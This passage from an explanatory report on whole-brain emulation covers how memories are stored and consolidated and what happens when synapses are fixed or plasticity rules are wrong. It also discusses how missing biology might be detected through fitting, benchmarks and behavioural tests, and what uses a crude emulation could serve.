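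In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used electron microscopy to reconstruct a different hippocampal pathway from the one Ryan's team tested. They found that cells active during learning had no strong preference for connecting to each other. Instead, these cells had gained connections through multi-synaptic boutons, which are swellings on an axon that each contact several spines. This would make a particular memory harder to find in a connectome, but someone who copies every connection doesn't need to find it.

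In *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (2026), Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato and colleagues tested how many synapses can be lost before a memory fails. They taught mice to fear one place and to find sugar in a maze, then activated neurons that put the mice into artificial hibernation for two days. According to Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought*, the hippocampus lost more than half its synapses within a day. Afterwards, the mice remembered both tasks as well as mice that hadn't hibernated. Multi-synaptic boutons and tight clusters of memory-related synapses had mostly survived, regardless of spine size. In mice that received long anaesthesia and a drug that blocks synaptic strengthening, those clusters broke up and the memories didn't last.

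An emulation might still need the half of the synapses that the mice lost. Mackenzie (2026), in *How memories may survive hibernation*, reports that the mice quickly regrew the lost connections, and the team tested their memory only after hibernation. A brain scanned midway through hibernation would lack synapses that a living mouse would soon have regrown, and a fixed model of that brain could never regrow them. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention that cold similarly makes spines on hippocampal neurons disappear, and that warming makes them reappear in the same places.

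Some evidence points to storage inside cells. Johansson and colleagues (2014) repeatedly stimulated the inputs to single neurons in the cerebellum of ferrets, then gave a second signal after a fixed delay. The neurons learned to pause at about the right time, even though nothing in the input marked the delay. The team argued that a timing mechanism inside the cell had learned the delay. The Transmitter's *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’* (2026) describes a proposal that astrocytes, a type of glia, also hold part of the memory trace. Most of the evidence still favours synapses for memories of events and places. But an emulation that copied only synapses might remember a piano lesson well but play with poor timing.

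### From an experience to a lasting memory

A new memory goes through several processes, which begin within milliseconds and can continue for years.

When spikes arrive in quick succession, leftover calcium in the end of the axon makes each spike release more transmitter, or the supply of transmitter runs low and each spike releases less. These short-term changes fade within seconds. Modellers have equations for them, and some large simulations already include them.

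**Long-term potentiation.** If a synapse is active while the receiving neuron is already excited, it can become stronger for hours or longer. At many synapses, this depends on the NMDA receptor, a channel that a magnesium ion normally plugs. The channel opens only if glutamate binds to it and the neuron's voltage is high enough to push the magnesium out. Calcium then enters and starts reactions that add glutamate receptors of another type to the synapse, so later spikes have a larger effect.

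**Protein synthesis.** Without new proteins, much of a synapse's strengthening fades within a few hours. Frey and Morris (1997), in *Synaptic tagging and long-term potentiation*, found that a weakly stimulated synapse could stay strengthened if other synapses on the same neuron had recently received strong stimulation. The weak synapse apparently captured proteins that the neuron had made for the others. This may be why people sometimes remember trivial details from the day of an important event. Point-neuron models do not include this shared supply of proteins.

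Modelling protein production with a single delay wouldn't be enough either. In *A Critical Time Window of Neocortex Modulation for Remote Fear Memory*, researchers injected anisomycin, which blocks protein production, into part of the frontal cortex of rats that had learned to fear a place. An injection half an hour after training weakened the memory on day 2 but not on day 14. An injection 18 hours after training weakened it on day 14 but not on day 2, and injections at 9 or 36 hours had no effect. A modeller who checked the emulation only on day 2 would miss the later process.

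**Consolidation during sleep.** Consolidation turns a fragile memory into a durable one. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) found that hippocampal neurons that fired together as rats explored tended to fire together again when the rats slept, which is called replay. Girardeau and colleagues (2009) interrupted the brief bursts of activity in which much of this replay occurs, and the rats learned a maze more slowly. An emulation without sleep pressure might never enter the state that produces replay, even if its synapses could change.

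**Changes over weeks and years.** As a memory ages, its trace in the cortex becomes more important. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* describes fear-memory cells in the mouse hippocampus that gain spines quickly and lose the extra ones within two weeks. Cells in the frontal cortex gain spines gradually, but they don't gain them if researchers block the output of the hippocampal cells. Rugg and Renoult (2025) describe how the hippocampus helps recreate the cortical activity of the original experience, and how memories change later.

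Retrieving a memory can also make it fragile again. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* cites studies in which a drug given around the time of recall weakened an old fear. The effect appeared when researchers tested the fear a day later, because restabilising a memory takes hours and requires new proteins. If a model reproduced the fragility but not the restabilising, recalling old memories would damage them.

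### One plasticity rule

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the rule mentioned earlier for its computing cost, changes the strength w of a synapse according to the gap Δt between an upstream spike and a downstream one:

upstream neuron fires first: Δw = A₊ · e^(−Δt/τ₊)

downstream neuron fires first: Δw = −A₋ · e^(−Δt/τ₋)

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. Suppose w is 1, both A's are 0.01 and both τ's are 20 milliseconds. If the upstream neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the downstream one, w rises by 0.01 × e^(−0.5), or 0.0061. After 60 such pairs, w is 1.36. If the order is reversed, 60 pairs reduce w to 0.64. Bi and Poo (1998) used 60 pairings in rat neurons grown in dishes and found both strengthening and weakening.

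No scan measures A₊, A₋, τ₊ or τ₋. An electron microscope shows the size of a synapse, which gives some information about w but not about how w will change after the next spike. The values also differ between types of synapse. Bell and colleagues (1997) found synapses in electric fish with the signs reversed, so an input that arrives just before a spike becomes weaker.

Dopamine can determine whether the change happens. Yagishita and colleagues (2014) stimulated single spines in slices of mouse striatum and found that they grew only if dopamine arrived within about two seconds after the stimulation. A modeller can represent this with a trace that marks recently active synapses, and let w change by the trace multiplied by the dopamine level. The model then learns nothing at these synapses without dopamine, and if dopamine is frozen at a high level, it reinforces whatever it does.

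Plasticity rules may also vary between individuals of the same species. *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1* (Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that young mice form a certain fear memory by long-term potentiation, while old mice form an equally good one by adding second inputs to existing spines. If people differ in the same way, rules from young tissue would be a poor guide to the brain of someone who died at 85.

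### Growth, insulation and new neurons

Brains also gain and lose connections. In *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus*, Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015) imaged spines in one part of the mouse hippocampus and estimated that they last one to two weeks on average. Spines in the cortex last much longer. Yang and colleagues (2014) found that mice grew new cortical spines within hours of practising on a rotating rod, and grew fewer if they couldn't sleep afterwards. To reproduce this, a model must be able to join neurons that weren't connected in the scan. It therefore needs data on which axons pass close enough to which dendrites to connect, as well as which ones already touch. The scan can supply that data, but it doesn't show which of the many possible new contacts will form and survive.

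Neuroscientists disagree about whether memories can rest on such unstable parts. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* contrasts molecular neuroscientists, who look for storage in a stable set of strengthened synapses, with systems neuroscientists, who study patterns of activity that drift over time. If drift is normal, an emulation whose activity patterns changed from week to week wouldn't necessarily be failing. But builders would have to know how much drift a living brain shows before they could judge the drift in an emulation.

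Glial cells wrap many axons in myelin, a fatty layer that speeds up spikes, and this insulation also changes with experience. McKenzie and colleagues (2014) prevented adult mice from making new myelin, and the mice were worse at learning to run on a wheel with unevenly spaced rungs. Pan and colleagues (2020) found that similar mice remembered a frightening place normally after a day but poorly after a month. An electron microscope shows existing myelin clearly, so an emulation could start with the right signal delays but couldn't adjust them.

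Wrong delays would also disturb learning at synapses. A spike takes 10 milliseconds to travel 6 centimetres at 6 metres a second, but 25 milliseconds at 2.4 metres a second. If the faster spike arrives 10 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, the slower one arrives 5 milliseconds after it. Under the rule above, the same experience would then weaken the synapse instead of strengthening it.

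Neuroscientists still disagree about whether adults grow many new neurons. Spalding and colleagues (2013) measured carbon-14 from nuclear tests in the DNA of human brain cells and estimated that each hippocampus gains about 700 neurons a day. Sorrells and colleagues (2018) looked for young neurons under the microscope and found none in adults, while Boldrini and colleagues (2018) found thousands. The groups used tissue of different quality and disagreed about which molecular markers identify a young neuron.

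In July 2025, Dumitru and colleagues published *Identification of proliferating neural progenitors in the adult human hippocampus*. They examined gene activity in individual cell nuclei from donors as old as 78 and found dividing precursors of neurons in adults. The number varied greatly, and some adults had hardly any. This makes it hard to maintain that neurogenesis always stops in childhood, but the presence of dividing precursors doesn't establish how many neurons mature or what those neurons do.

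An emulation that grew no neurons would be missing about 42,000 after a month, out of 86 billion, by the carbon-14 estimate. Their absence might still matter because they would all belong to one small region. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* summarises experiments in which new neurons gradually made mice's memories less precise and more general, while mice without them kept precise memories for longer. Nobody knows whether this happens in people. In an early emulation, the missing neurons would probably be much less noticeable than the inability to change existing synapses.

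### A minute, an hour and a month with fixed synapses

The closest human comparison is Henry Molaison, long known only as H.M. In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed most of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that Molaison's intelligence was intact and that he remembered his childhood, but he forgot new events as soon as his attention moved on. He once kept the number 584 in mind for 15 minutes by working out sums with its digits. A minute or so after he stopped, he had forgotten both the number and being asked to remember it.

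Milner also had Molaison trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He became much better at it over three days, though he never remembered having done it before. He was also quicker to recognise pictures he had seen earlier, an effect called priming. He could still learn in these ways because he had lost only particular regions, and synapses in the rest of his brain could still change. An emulation whose synapses were all fixed would lose these abilities too.

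| Ability | Molaison | Emulation with all synapses fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling childhood | Largely kept | Kept, if the scan captured it |
| Holding a number in mind | Kept | Kept only if ongoing activity holds it |
| Priming | Kept | Lost |
| Learning mirror drawing | Kept | Lost |
| Remembering the lesson | Lost | Lost |

Habituation, the fading response to a repeated harmless stimulus, would also largely disappear. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, repeated touches make sensory neurons release less transmitter, and after days of training the neurons have fewer synapses. A person in a quiet room soon stops noticing a ticking clock. Without these synaptic changes, an emulation would have to rely on adaptation within its neurons, which simple integrate-and-fire neurons lack, so the clock might remain as distracting as it was at first.

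Working memory, which holds a few items in mind for seconds, is harder to predict. Funahashi, Bruce and Goldman-Rakic (1989) found neurons in monkeys' frontal cortex that kept firing while the animals remembered where a light had appeared. Fixed synapses can support this, because the signal circulates through a loop of neurons. But Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks (2008), in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory*, showed in a model that synapses could also hold an item by staying briefly stronger after use, with little firing in the meantime. If human brains rely on both, an emulation with completely fixed synapses might lose track of a long sentence. Builders could avoid this with little extra computation by simulating short-term synaptic changes and leaving out only the lasting ones.

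With that addition, the emulation might seem normal for a minute. It could recognise a friend's voice, answer a question about her wedding and make a new joke, because combining old knowledge in new ways doesn't require new synapses.

After an hour, an emulation that couldn't form lasting memories would be repeating itself. It could follow each paragraph of an article but wouldn't know at the end how the article began, unless it had kept rehearsing the opening. A mathematician emulated on the way into an exam might still do well, since most of her skill comes from years of earlier study and she could write intermediate results on paper. But she would have to reread her notes each time her attention wandered, and some problems may require one idea to settle in memory before the next can build on it. Nobody has tested how much of an hour's hard thinking depends on lasting changes in synapses.

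After a month, an emulation with fixed synapses would still think it was the day of the scan. It would remember that morning as clearly as it did at the start, including trivial details that the living person would have forgotten by the evening, because fixed synapses can't fade either. Each time its operators told it that the original person had died, it would be hearing the news for the first time. It could use a diary, as some patients with amnesia do, but it would need to reread it whenever it wanted to know what had happened. It would also be no better at any task after a month of practice, which limits its economic value.

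### Plasticity with the wrong rules

Builders who want to avoid the problems of fixed synapses could switch plasticity on, using their best guess at its rules. If those rules are wrong, the emulation's faults can grow, whereas fixed synapses keep them roughly constant.

**Runaway strengthening** is the most basic danger. Synapses that help a neuron fire become stronger, so they make it fire more often, which strengthens them again. If a synapse gained 1 percent a minute, it would be about 1.8 times as strong after an hour and 119 times as strong after eight. Long before then, the network might start firing in synchrony, as a brain does in a seizure. The opposite error would let synapses weaken until the network fell silent.

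Even without this feedback, small errors add up. Suppose two unrelated neurons each fire five times a second at random. Under the rule above, chance pairings strengthen their synapse by 0.5 × A₊ a second on average and weaken it by 0.5 × A₋. When both A's are 0.01, the changes cancel. If the modeller sets A₋ 5 percent too low, the synapse gains 0.00025 a second and grows from 1 to 1.9 in an hour. If A₋ is 5 percent too high, the synapse falls to 0.1 in the same time. To keep the drift below 10 percent for a year, the two values would have to match to better than one part in a million.

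No biologist could measure them that precisely, and no brain could depend on such a match, so real synapses must have some protection that this simple rule leaves out. Bi and Poo found that strong synapses gained proportionally less than weak ones. In models, this stops synapses from growing without limit, but it also tends to pull them back towards a moderate strength, which gradually erases what they had stored.

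New learning can **overwrite** old memories even if an emulation's overall activity looks healthy. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small artificial network to add one to other numbers and then trained it to add two. It quickly forgot the first set of sums as it learned the second, an effect they called catastrophic interference. If each new memory reset a random 1 percent of an emulation's synapses, 37 percent of the original ones would be untouched after 100 memories, and under 1 percent after 500. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that brains avoid this by learning quickly in the hippocampus and replaying new memories among old ones, so that the cortex can adjust slowly. An emulation that learned at the right speed but never replayed anything might get good at new work while forgetting its childhood.

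**Personality could drift** if many small changes accumulated in the same direction. If the model exaggerated the effects of dopamine, passing interests might become compulsions, as happens in some patients with Parkinson's disease who take dopamine drugs. If it strengthened fearful memories too easily, the emulated person might become more anxious each week. People change too, so an observer couldn't attribute every change to an error in the model. Each day's behaviour might also seem to follow naturally from the day before, even if the person a year later was very different from the original.

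Living brains have homeostatic processes, which bring activity back towards a normal range. When Turrigiano and colleagues (1998) silenced rat cortical neurons in a dish for two days, the neurons' excitatory synapses became stronger. When the team made the neurons overactive instead, the synapses became weaker. The neurons scaled their synapses by roughly the same factor, which can preserve what they have learned. For example, if a neuron has three synapses with strengths of 1, 2 and 4, and learning doubles the third to 8, the total rises from 7 to 11. The neuron then multiplies each strength by 7/11, which gives about 0.6, 1.3 and 5.1 and returns the total to 7. The third synapse is still eight times as strong as the first.

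Neurons can also become less excitable by changing their ion channels, and inhibitory synapses can strengthen when a circuit is too active. Sleep may help too. De Vivo and colleagues (2017) measured thousands of synapses in the mouse cortex and found that their contact area was about 18 percent smaller after sleep than after time awake, though the largest synapses changed little. Brains can compensate for lost connections. Technology Networks' *Cutting Brain Connections Can Boost Memory* describes mice in which engineered astrocytes removed about 27 percent of the excitatory synapses in one hippocampal circuit, after which the remaining synapses became stronger.

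Adding synaptic scaling wouldn't be enough to keep an emulation stable, because scaling takes hours or days and runaway activity can develop within minutes. Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli (2017), in *The temporal paradox of Hebbian learning and homeostatic plasticity*, pointed out that simulated networks stay stable only if something corrects them within seconds or minutes. They argued that brains must also have faster processes, but researchers haven't established which ones contribute most. A modeller can invent a fast correction that keeps firing rates normal. That would prevent seizures, but it wouldn't protect the memories, because many different sets of synapses produce the same firing rates.

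Testing whether a rule is right also takes a long time. The Fudan model ran at least 65 times slower than real time, and at that speed a simulated month would take more than five years. Even in a real-time model, each attempt would take a month, and some of the processes that stabilise memories last for years.

Builders could limit the risk by letting only the hippocampus learn and holding synapses in the rest of the brain constant. Such an emulation might remember yesterday's mirror-drawing lesson but draw no better for it, which is almost the reverse of Molaison's condition. Because the cortex couldn't take over older memories, each week's memories would have to compete with the previous week's for the same hippocampal synapses.

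## How missing biology would be detected

An emulation can lack much of this biology and still look right, because its builders adjust it until it behaves correctly in the conditions they have recorded. The adjustments can hide a fault until the conditions change.

### How fitting hides a fault

Fitting a model means changing its unknown values until its output matches recordings. Fitting can't add a process that the model lacks, but it can change other values until they have the same effect. The neuron whose resistance made up for an unknown modulator was a simple case, and the same thing can happen in a circuit.

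Suppose that a circuit keeps an item in working memory by passing activity round a loop of neurons. Its activity r follows

τ · dr/dt = −r + w · r + k · I

Here I is the input, k scales it, τ sets how slowly the neurons respond, and w is the strength of the loop. When the input stops, the activity fades with a time constant of τ / (1 − w), so a stronger loop holds the item for longer. Suppose also that dopamine strengthens the loop, so that w = 0.5 + 0.4 · D, and that D is 1 in a rested person and 0.5 after a night without sleep. These numbers are invented. If τ is 100 milliseconds and k is 1, then w is 0.9 in the rested person, and the activity fades with a time constant of one second.

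A builder who doesn't know about dopamine sets the loop's strength to 0.5, the value from the scan. The model's activity then fades five times too fast, so the fitting program raises τ to 500 milliseconds and k to 5. This in effect fixes dopamine at its rested level. The model now responds to every possible input exactly as the rested circuit does, so no further recordings of a rested person could reveal the mistake.

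| Condition | Activity left after one second, living circuit | Activity left, model |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 37% | 37% |
| After a night without sleep | 5% | 37% |
| Rested, dopamine receptors blocked | Under 1% | 37% |
| Rested, loop cut | Under 0.01% | 14% |

After a sleepless night, the person forgets the item but the emulation remembers it. Testers who looked only for poor performance would miss this fault, because the emulation does better than the person. Blocking dopamine receptors or cutting the loop exposes the fault within a second, without keeping anyone awake. A volunteer could take a receptor-blocking drug before being scanned, but researchers could cut the loop only in an animal.

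### A simulated fish with known mechanisms

The true mechanism of a real brain isn't fully known, so nobody can check a fitted model against it to see what the model got wrong. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, therefore used a simulated zebrafish larva. They modelled 36 units of its circuit for responding to visual motion, and knew every connection. An AI system wrote hundreds of candidate programs and kept improving those that best predicted the circuit's activity in response to three patterns of moving stripes.

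The best program's error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but its predictions became much worse on a fourth pattern, which the team had held back. In the simulated fish, one group of neurons gets its signals from an earlier group. The program had mostly failed to find those connections and relied instead on loops within the later group, which don't exist in the simulated fish.

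The team ran the search again with a list of which connections exist, but not their strengths. The best program from this search did far better on the fourth pattern. It also identified which listed connections excite and which inhibit, and its error in measuring the neurons' influence on one another was more than 30 times smaller.

This is good news for builders who have a connectome, but it doesn't show that correct wiring protects a model against missing biology. The search had access to all 36 units, the signals from the eyes, and whether the fish was swimming, which changes how fast some of the neurons respond. The experiment included no equivalent of a modulator that nobody had measured.

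Lueckmann and colleagues also found that a prediction score can rank the true model below a useless one. When they withheld the signals from the eyes, the fish's actual circuit predicted its activity less well than a baseline that repeated each neuron's recent average. Without that input, the circuit settled to rest, while the recorded activity continued.

### Benchmarks that predict activity

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is the main benchmark of this kind for a whole vertebrate brain. It uses recordings of 71,721 neurons in a living zebrafish larva, made over about two hours under nine visual conditions. A model receives 4 or 256 frames of past activity, each lasting 0.9 seconds, and has to predict the next 32, or about half a minute. Its score is the average error per neuron, measured as a change in brightness relative to the neuron's baseline, so lower is better.

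*Aster* (Bicker, 2026) gives scores for the easiest version, predicting one frame from the previous four. The best model designed by people has an error of 0.0182, or about 1.8 percent of baseline brightness. Bicker's AI system wrote a model that matched that error with less than a 190th of the computing. The lowest error Bicker cites is 0.0176, from a model in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025).

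These scores are weak evidence of fidelity. A neuron can fire dozens of spikes in one frame, and the microscope records only the slow calcium signal that follows them. Nobody knows the lowest error that a perfect model could reach, because brain activity is partly random. The ZAPBench paper lists neuromodulation among the unobserved processes that contribute to this apparent randomness, so the error caused by omitting a modulator from a model could be mistaken for noise.

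Crude methods also do well. One baseline repeats each neuron's average response to earlier showings of the same stimulus. With four frames of context, only 53 of 120 model runs beat it at predicting the 32nd frame. The leading models are simulations, because they forecast activity from patterns in past activity. Emulations can be tested on the benchmark too, and a connectome of the same fish is in progress.

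Other benchmarks have similar limits. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) tested 12 forecasting models on activity in the mouse cortex, and the successful ones beat simple controls up to a little over a second ahead. *BrainWideBench* (2026) tests models on filling in the activity of hidden neurons as well as on forecasting. When its test data came later than the training data, prediction became so hard that the benchmark could barely distinguish good models from bad ones. Either slow changes in the animals' internal state or drift in the recording equipment could explain this difficulty.

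### Why disturbing a brain reveals more

If two neurons usually fire together, the first may drive the second, or a third may drive both. A model with either arrangement can predict their ordinary activity. If an experimenter activates only the first neuron and the second stays silent, the model in which the first drives the second is wrong.

Lueckmann and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their simulated fish by pushing its circuit to maximum activity and watching it settle. The program that had failed on the fourth pattern oscillated and settled at the wrong speed, while the one built on the known connections closely matched the simulated fish. Lueckmann and colleagues recommend judging models mainly by how they respond to unfamiliar stimuli or deliberate disturbances. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to go further and measure an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron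 influences the others.

To find slow faults, such as a missing hormone, testers would have to disturb slow processes, because a flash of light on a few neurons won't reveal them. They could keep an animal awake, withhold food or give it a drug, and then do the equivalent to the model. For a human emulation, they would have to make many of these measurements before the scan, while the person was alive. If the volunteer took every test rested, fed and calm, the results would cover only the conditions in which a frozen model looks best.

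### Testing the network and the person

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes testing an emulation at two levels. At the network level, testers would compare how often neurons fire, how the intervals between their spikes vary, how strongly their activity is correlated, and whether particular sequences of spikes recur. They would also stimulate the network and measure the complexity of its response. They need several measures because two networks can have the same average firing rate even if one fires steadily and the other in bursts.

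No method can record every neuron in a living human brain, so most of these comparisons would have to use values typical of people in general. The network tests could therefore show that an emulation was unlike any healthy brain, but seldom that it was unlike a particular person's.

That would depend mainly on the second level, the person, for which psychologists already have many standard tests:

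| Ability | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Working memory | N-back: say whether each letter matches the one shown N letters earlier |
| Memory after a delay | Pick out an abstract figure seen some time before |
| Flexible thinking | Wisconsin Card Sorting: work out a sorting rule, then notice when it changes |
| Attention and self-control | Stroop: name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green |
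| Planning | Tower of London: plan a series of moves |
| Language | Retell a story or describe a picture |
| Individual knowledge | Recall private memories, or answer questions from one's own profession |

The emulation's test results should match the original person's, even where that person did poorly. If the person was dyslexic, the emulation should be too. To test private memories, the person could seal a list of questions and answers before the scan, choosing events that appear in no diary, message or photograph. A language model trained on the person's papers could then only guess at the answers.

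Linssen and Koene warn that neither level has an agreed set of tests, and that nobody knows which scores would be good enough. Koene (2025) adds in *From Structure to Self* that the right measures depend on what the emulation is for. A pass mark is hard to set partly because people vary from day to day. Suppose a battery has 40 independent tests, and the original person, retaking any one of them, would fall outside the accepted range 5 percent of the time. That person would have an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of falling outside the range on at least one test. A perfect emulation would fail as often, so it shouldn't be required to pass every test.

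Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient, and the loop circuit shows one reason why.

They also expect uploading to change a person's personality, needs and goals, since waking up without a biological body would be a drastic change. An emulation that becomes withdrawn might lack a hormone, or it might be grieving. They suggest testing immediately after the upload, before such changes build up. This could catch faults that show at once, but it would miss those that take weeks to appear.

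A partial solution is to run two versions from the same scan, one with a feature and one without it, and treat them alike. Both would have been through the same upheaval, so a consistent difference between them would suggest that the feature was responsible. This is a control, like replacing the worm's brain with a random network, but it can't reveal a process that both versions lack.

### Errors that look like missing biology

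Some faults come from the scan or the computer instead, such as **missed synapses**. Linssen and Koene point out that the map of a fly larva's brain appears to omit some real synapses, and that similar gaps in a human scan could erase old memories. If software misses 10 percent of synapses at random, it has a 10 percent chance of missing a connection made of one synapse and a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing a connection made of five. But real errors tend to cluster, because one break in a traced axon removes every synapse beyond it.

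An emulation with this fault would lack some old memories from the start but could form new ones, whereas one with fixed synapses would keep old memories but form no lasting new ones. It would be harder to distinguish from an emulation in the wrong chemical state, which might hold the same memories but be unable to retrieve them. To check, builders could change the levels of its modulators and ask about the missing memories again. They could also retrace the stored images with better software, since the images remain after the brain is gone.

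**Coarse time steps** can make neurons fire together when they shouldn't. With one-millisecond steps, a program may treat spikes that arrive 0.1 and 0.9 milliseconds into a step as simultaneous. The neurons that receive them are then more likely to reach their thresholds in the same step and pass the false synchrony on. The result could resemble the seizure-like activity caused by a bad plasticity rule. Linssen and Koene report that the false synchrony gradually disappears as the steps get shorter, so builders can test for it by halving the step and seeing whether the synchrony weakens.

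Rounding can make an emulation that includes a plasticity rule behave as if it had none. Some models store each synapse's strength in 8 bits or fewer. If 8 bits cover strengths from 0 to 4, the available values are about 0.016 apart. Under the plasticity rule described earlier, one pair of spikes raised a synapse's strength by 0.0061. A chip that rounds to the nearest value after every change would discard each of these increases, so after 60 pairs the strength would still be about 1 instead of 1.36.

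### When each omission would show

Nobody has tested an emulation for these faults, so all the times in the table are inferences. Those marked with an asterisk rest on reasoning alone, and the others are extrapolated from patients or animals. The tests are suggestions, some based on Linssen and Koene's list. The alternative causes are also inferences, except for the effects of missed synapses and coarse time steps, which Linssen and Koene describe.

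| Missing or wrong | When it would show | Test | What else could cause the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine absent | Seconds to minutes | Ask it to speak or move | Broken link to the virtual body |
| Modulators fixed in an unnatural mixture | Seconds* | Sealed questions about private memories | Missed synapses |
| Short-term synaptic changes | Seconds* | N-back, long sentences | A loop of neurons that is too weak |
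| Lasting synaptic changes | Minutes | Recall a new story after a distraction | Rounding |
| Modulators fixed in a normal state | Minutes to hours* | Give it bad news, then repeat the Stroop test | A body model that responds too weakly |
| Orexin | Hours | Watch it for a full day | Sleep pressure set too high |
| Sleep pressure and daily clock | About a day | Attention tests after a sleepless night | Dopamine frozen at its rested level |
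| Later stages of consolidation | Days to weeks | Test the same new memory after 1, 14 and 30 days | New learning that overwrites old |
| Cortisol | Days to weeks | Repeated questionnaires on mood and fatigue | Distress at being uploaded |
| New myelin | Weeks | Learn a movement, recall an event after a month | Faulty consolidation |
| Thyroid hormone | Weeks to months | Speed of thought, memory, mood | Gradual weakening of synapses |
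| Plasticity with the wrong rules | Minutes for runaway activity, months for changes in personality* | Network synchrony, yearly personality tests | Coarse time steps, or ordinary personal change |
| New neurons | Months, if at all* | Tell apart two similar memories | Missed synapses in the hippocampus |

Testers would have to rely almost entirely on behaviour to detect the slower faults. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recordings that cover most of a small animal's brain last minutes to hours, so testers could not compare a month of the model's activity with a month of the animal's.

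When two causes remain possible, builders can add the suspected missing process and check whether it also reproduces an effect they didn't use to tune it. Suppose an emulation hardly speaks, and adding dopamine makes it talkative. Almost any extra excitation might have done that. But if the same change also makes its working memory worsen after a sleepless night by as much as the original person's did, missing dopamine is a much more likely explanation for its lack of speech.

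## What a crude emulation could and could not be used for

A crude emulation could be useful for some purposes long before it behaves like a whole animal or person, because different purposes depend on different parts of the biology. Only some uses require real-time speed. A researcher can wait five minutes for one second of a fly's brain activity, but nobody could hold a conversation at that pace. The table's entries are inferred from flies, laboratory animals and patients.

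| Use | Biology needed besides neurons and wiring | Real time? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the neurons behind a quick reflex | Signs of synapses, rough firing thresholds | No |
| Predicting the first effects of a brain injury | The same, plus natural background activity | No |
| Predicting recovery from the injury | Plasticity, including homeostatic processes | No, but it means simulating months |
| Testing a drug | Whatever the drug acts on, and whatever changes during treatment | No |
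| Answering questions about a person's past | That person's own synaptic strengths, with modulators in a plausible state | Yes |
| Short expert tasks | The same, plus short-term synaptic changes | Preferably |
| A career, or a continued life | Nearly everything, including lasting memory | Yes |

### Finding neurons and removing them

The best-supported use of a crude emulation is narrowing down which neurons might matter for a behaviour. To silence a cell type in living flies, a laboratory needs a strain that lets it target that type, and many types have no such strain. In Shiu's model, anyone can silence any neuron. Thirty runs of one simulated second each take about 150 minutes on one processor thread. At thirty runs per neuron, silencing each of the 127,400 neurons in turn would take about 13 days on 1,000 threads. Silencing every possible pair would take about 2,300 years on the same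 threads, so researchers would still have to choose which pairs to try.

Eon Systems suggests that models with bodies could similarly be used to predict what a descending neuron does from the situations in which it becomes active. The company compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. Someone who knows the positions of those controls can predict a lot about where the car will go without modelling the engine. Such a model can therefore help researchers study what the brain commands, but not how the legs carry out the command.

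Researchers should trust the model more when it predicts that a neuron matters, which they can check in living flies, than when it predicts that a neuron doesn't matter. In the second case, the neuron may work through something the model lacks, such as the neuropeptides that Usnea seems to use.

A virtual lesion, in which a modeller deletes neurons to see what changes, is exact and reversible, and the result can be compared with an undamaged model that is otherwise identical. It is most useful for studying immediate effects. A person who loses speech after a stroke may regain some of it over months as the surviving connections change, but a model with fixed synapses could not recover this way. The model might also miss some immediate effects, because deleting a neuron that is silent in the model changes nothing, even if the real neuron is constantly active.

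Doctors can sometimes use much coarser models for such questions. Viktor Jirsa and colleagues published one such method, the Virtual Epileptic Patient, in 2017. It represents each brain region with a few equations and takes the links between regions from a scan of the patient. Researchers fit the model to the patient's recorded seizures, then remove regions from it to see whether the seizures still spread. The method can leave out single neurons because seizures involve large populations of them and the patient is still alive to be measured.

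### Testing a drug on a brain without its receptors

Antidepressants such as fluoxetine block the protein that carries serotonin back into the neurons that released it, so more serotonin stays outside the cells and acts on its receptors. If a model has no serotonin receptors, a is zero in the earlier equation for a neuromodulator, θ = θ₀ − a · m. The drug raises m, but the threshold doesn't move, so the model would predict no benefit and no side effects at any dose.

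A model can fail this test even if it matches the untreated brain perfectly. Suppose serotonin acts on the integrate-and-fire neuron from the first section through two types of receptor. One type raises the neuron's threshold by 3 millivolts, and the other lowers it by 3. The effects cancel, so the threshold stays at −50 millivolts and the neuron fires 36 times a second, the same rate as in a model without either receptor.

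| Drug | Living neuron, spikes a second | Model, spikes a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 36 |
| Blocks the receptor that lowers the threshold | 22 | 36 |
| Blocks the receptor that raises the threshold | 55 | 36 |

If a builder added a single serotonin variable and adjusted it until the model responded to fluoxetine as patients do, the model would reproduce only that result. It couldn't predict the effects of a new drug that acts on just one type of serotonin receptor. Fluoxetine also blocks its target within hours, but patients usually take weeks to feel much better, so the model would need to include the slow changes in between. Researchers still disagree about what those changes are.

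Drugs that act on parts the model does contain are better candidates. Diazepam strengthens fast inhibitory synapses, and a modeller can represent this effect by making inhibitory signals larger or longer. A crude emulation might then correctly predict that the drug stops a seizure. Many other epilepsy drugs block sodium channels, so testing them requires model neurons with explicit ion channels. In either case, the modeller must get the drug's concentration in the brain from other data, because the emulation does not include the liver, which breaks the drug down.

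### What would survive of a person

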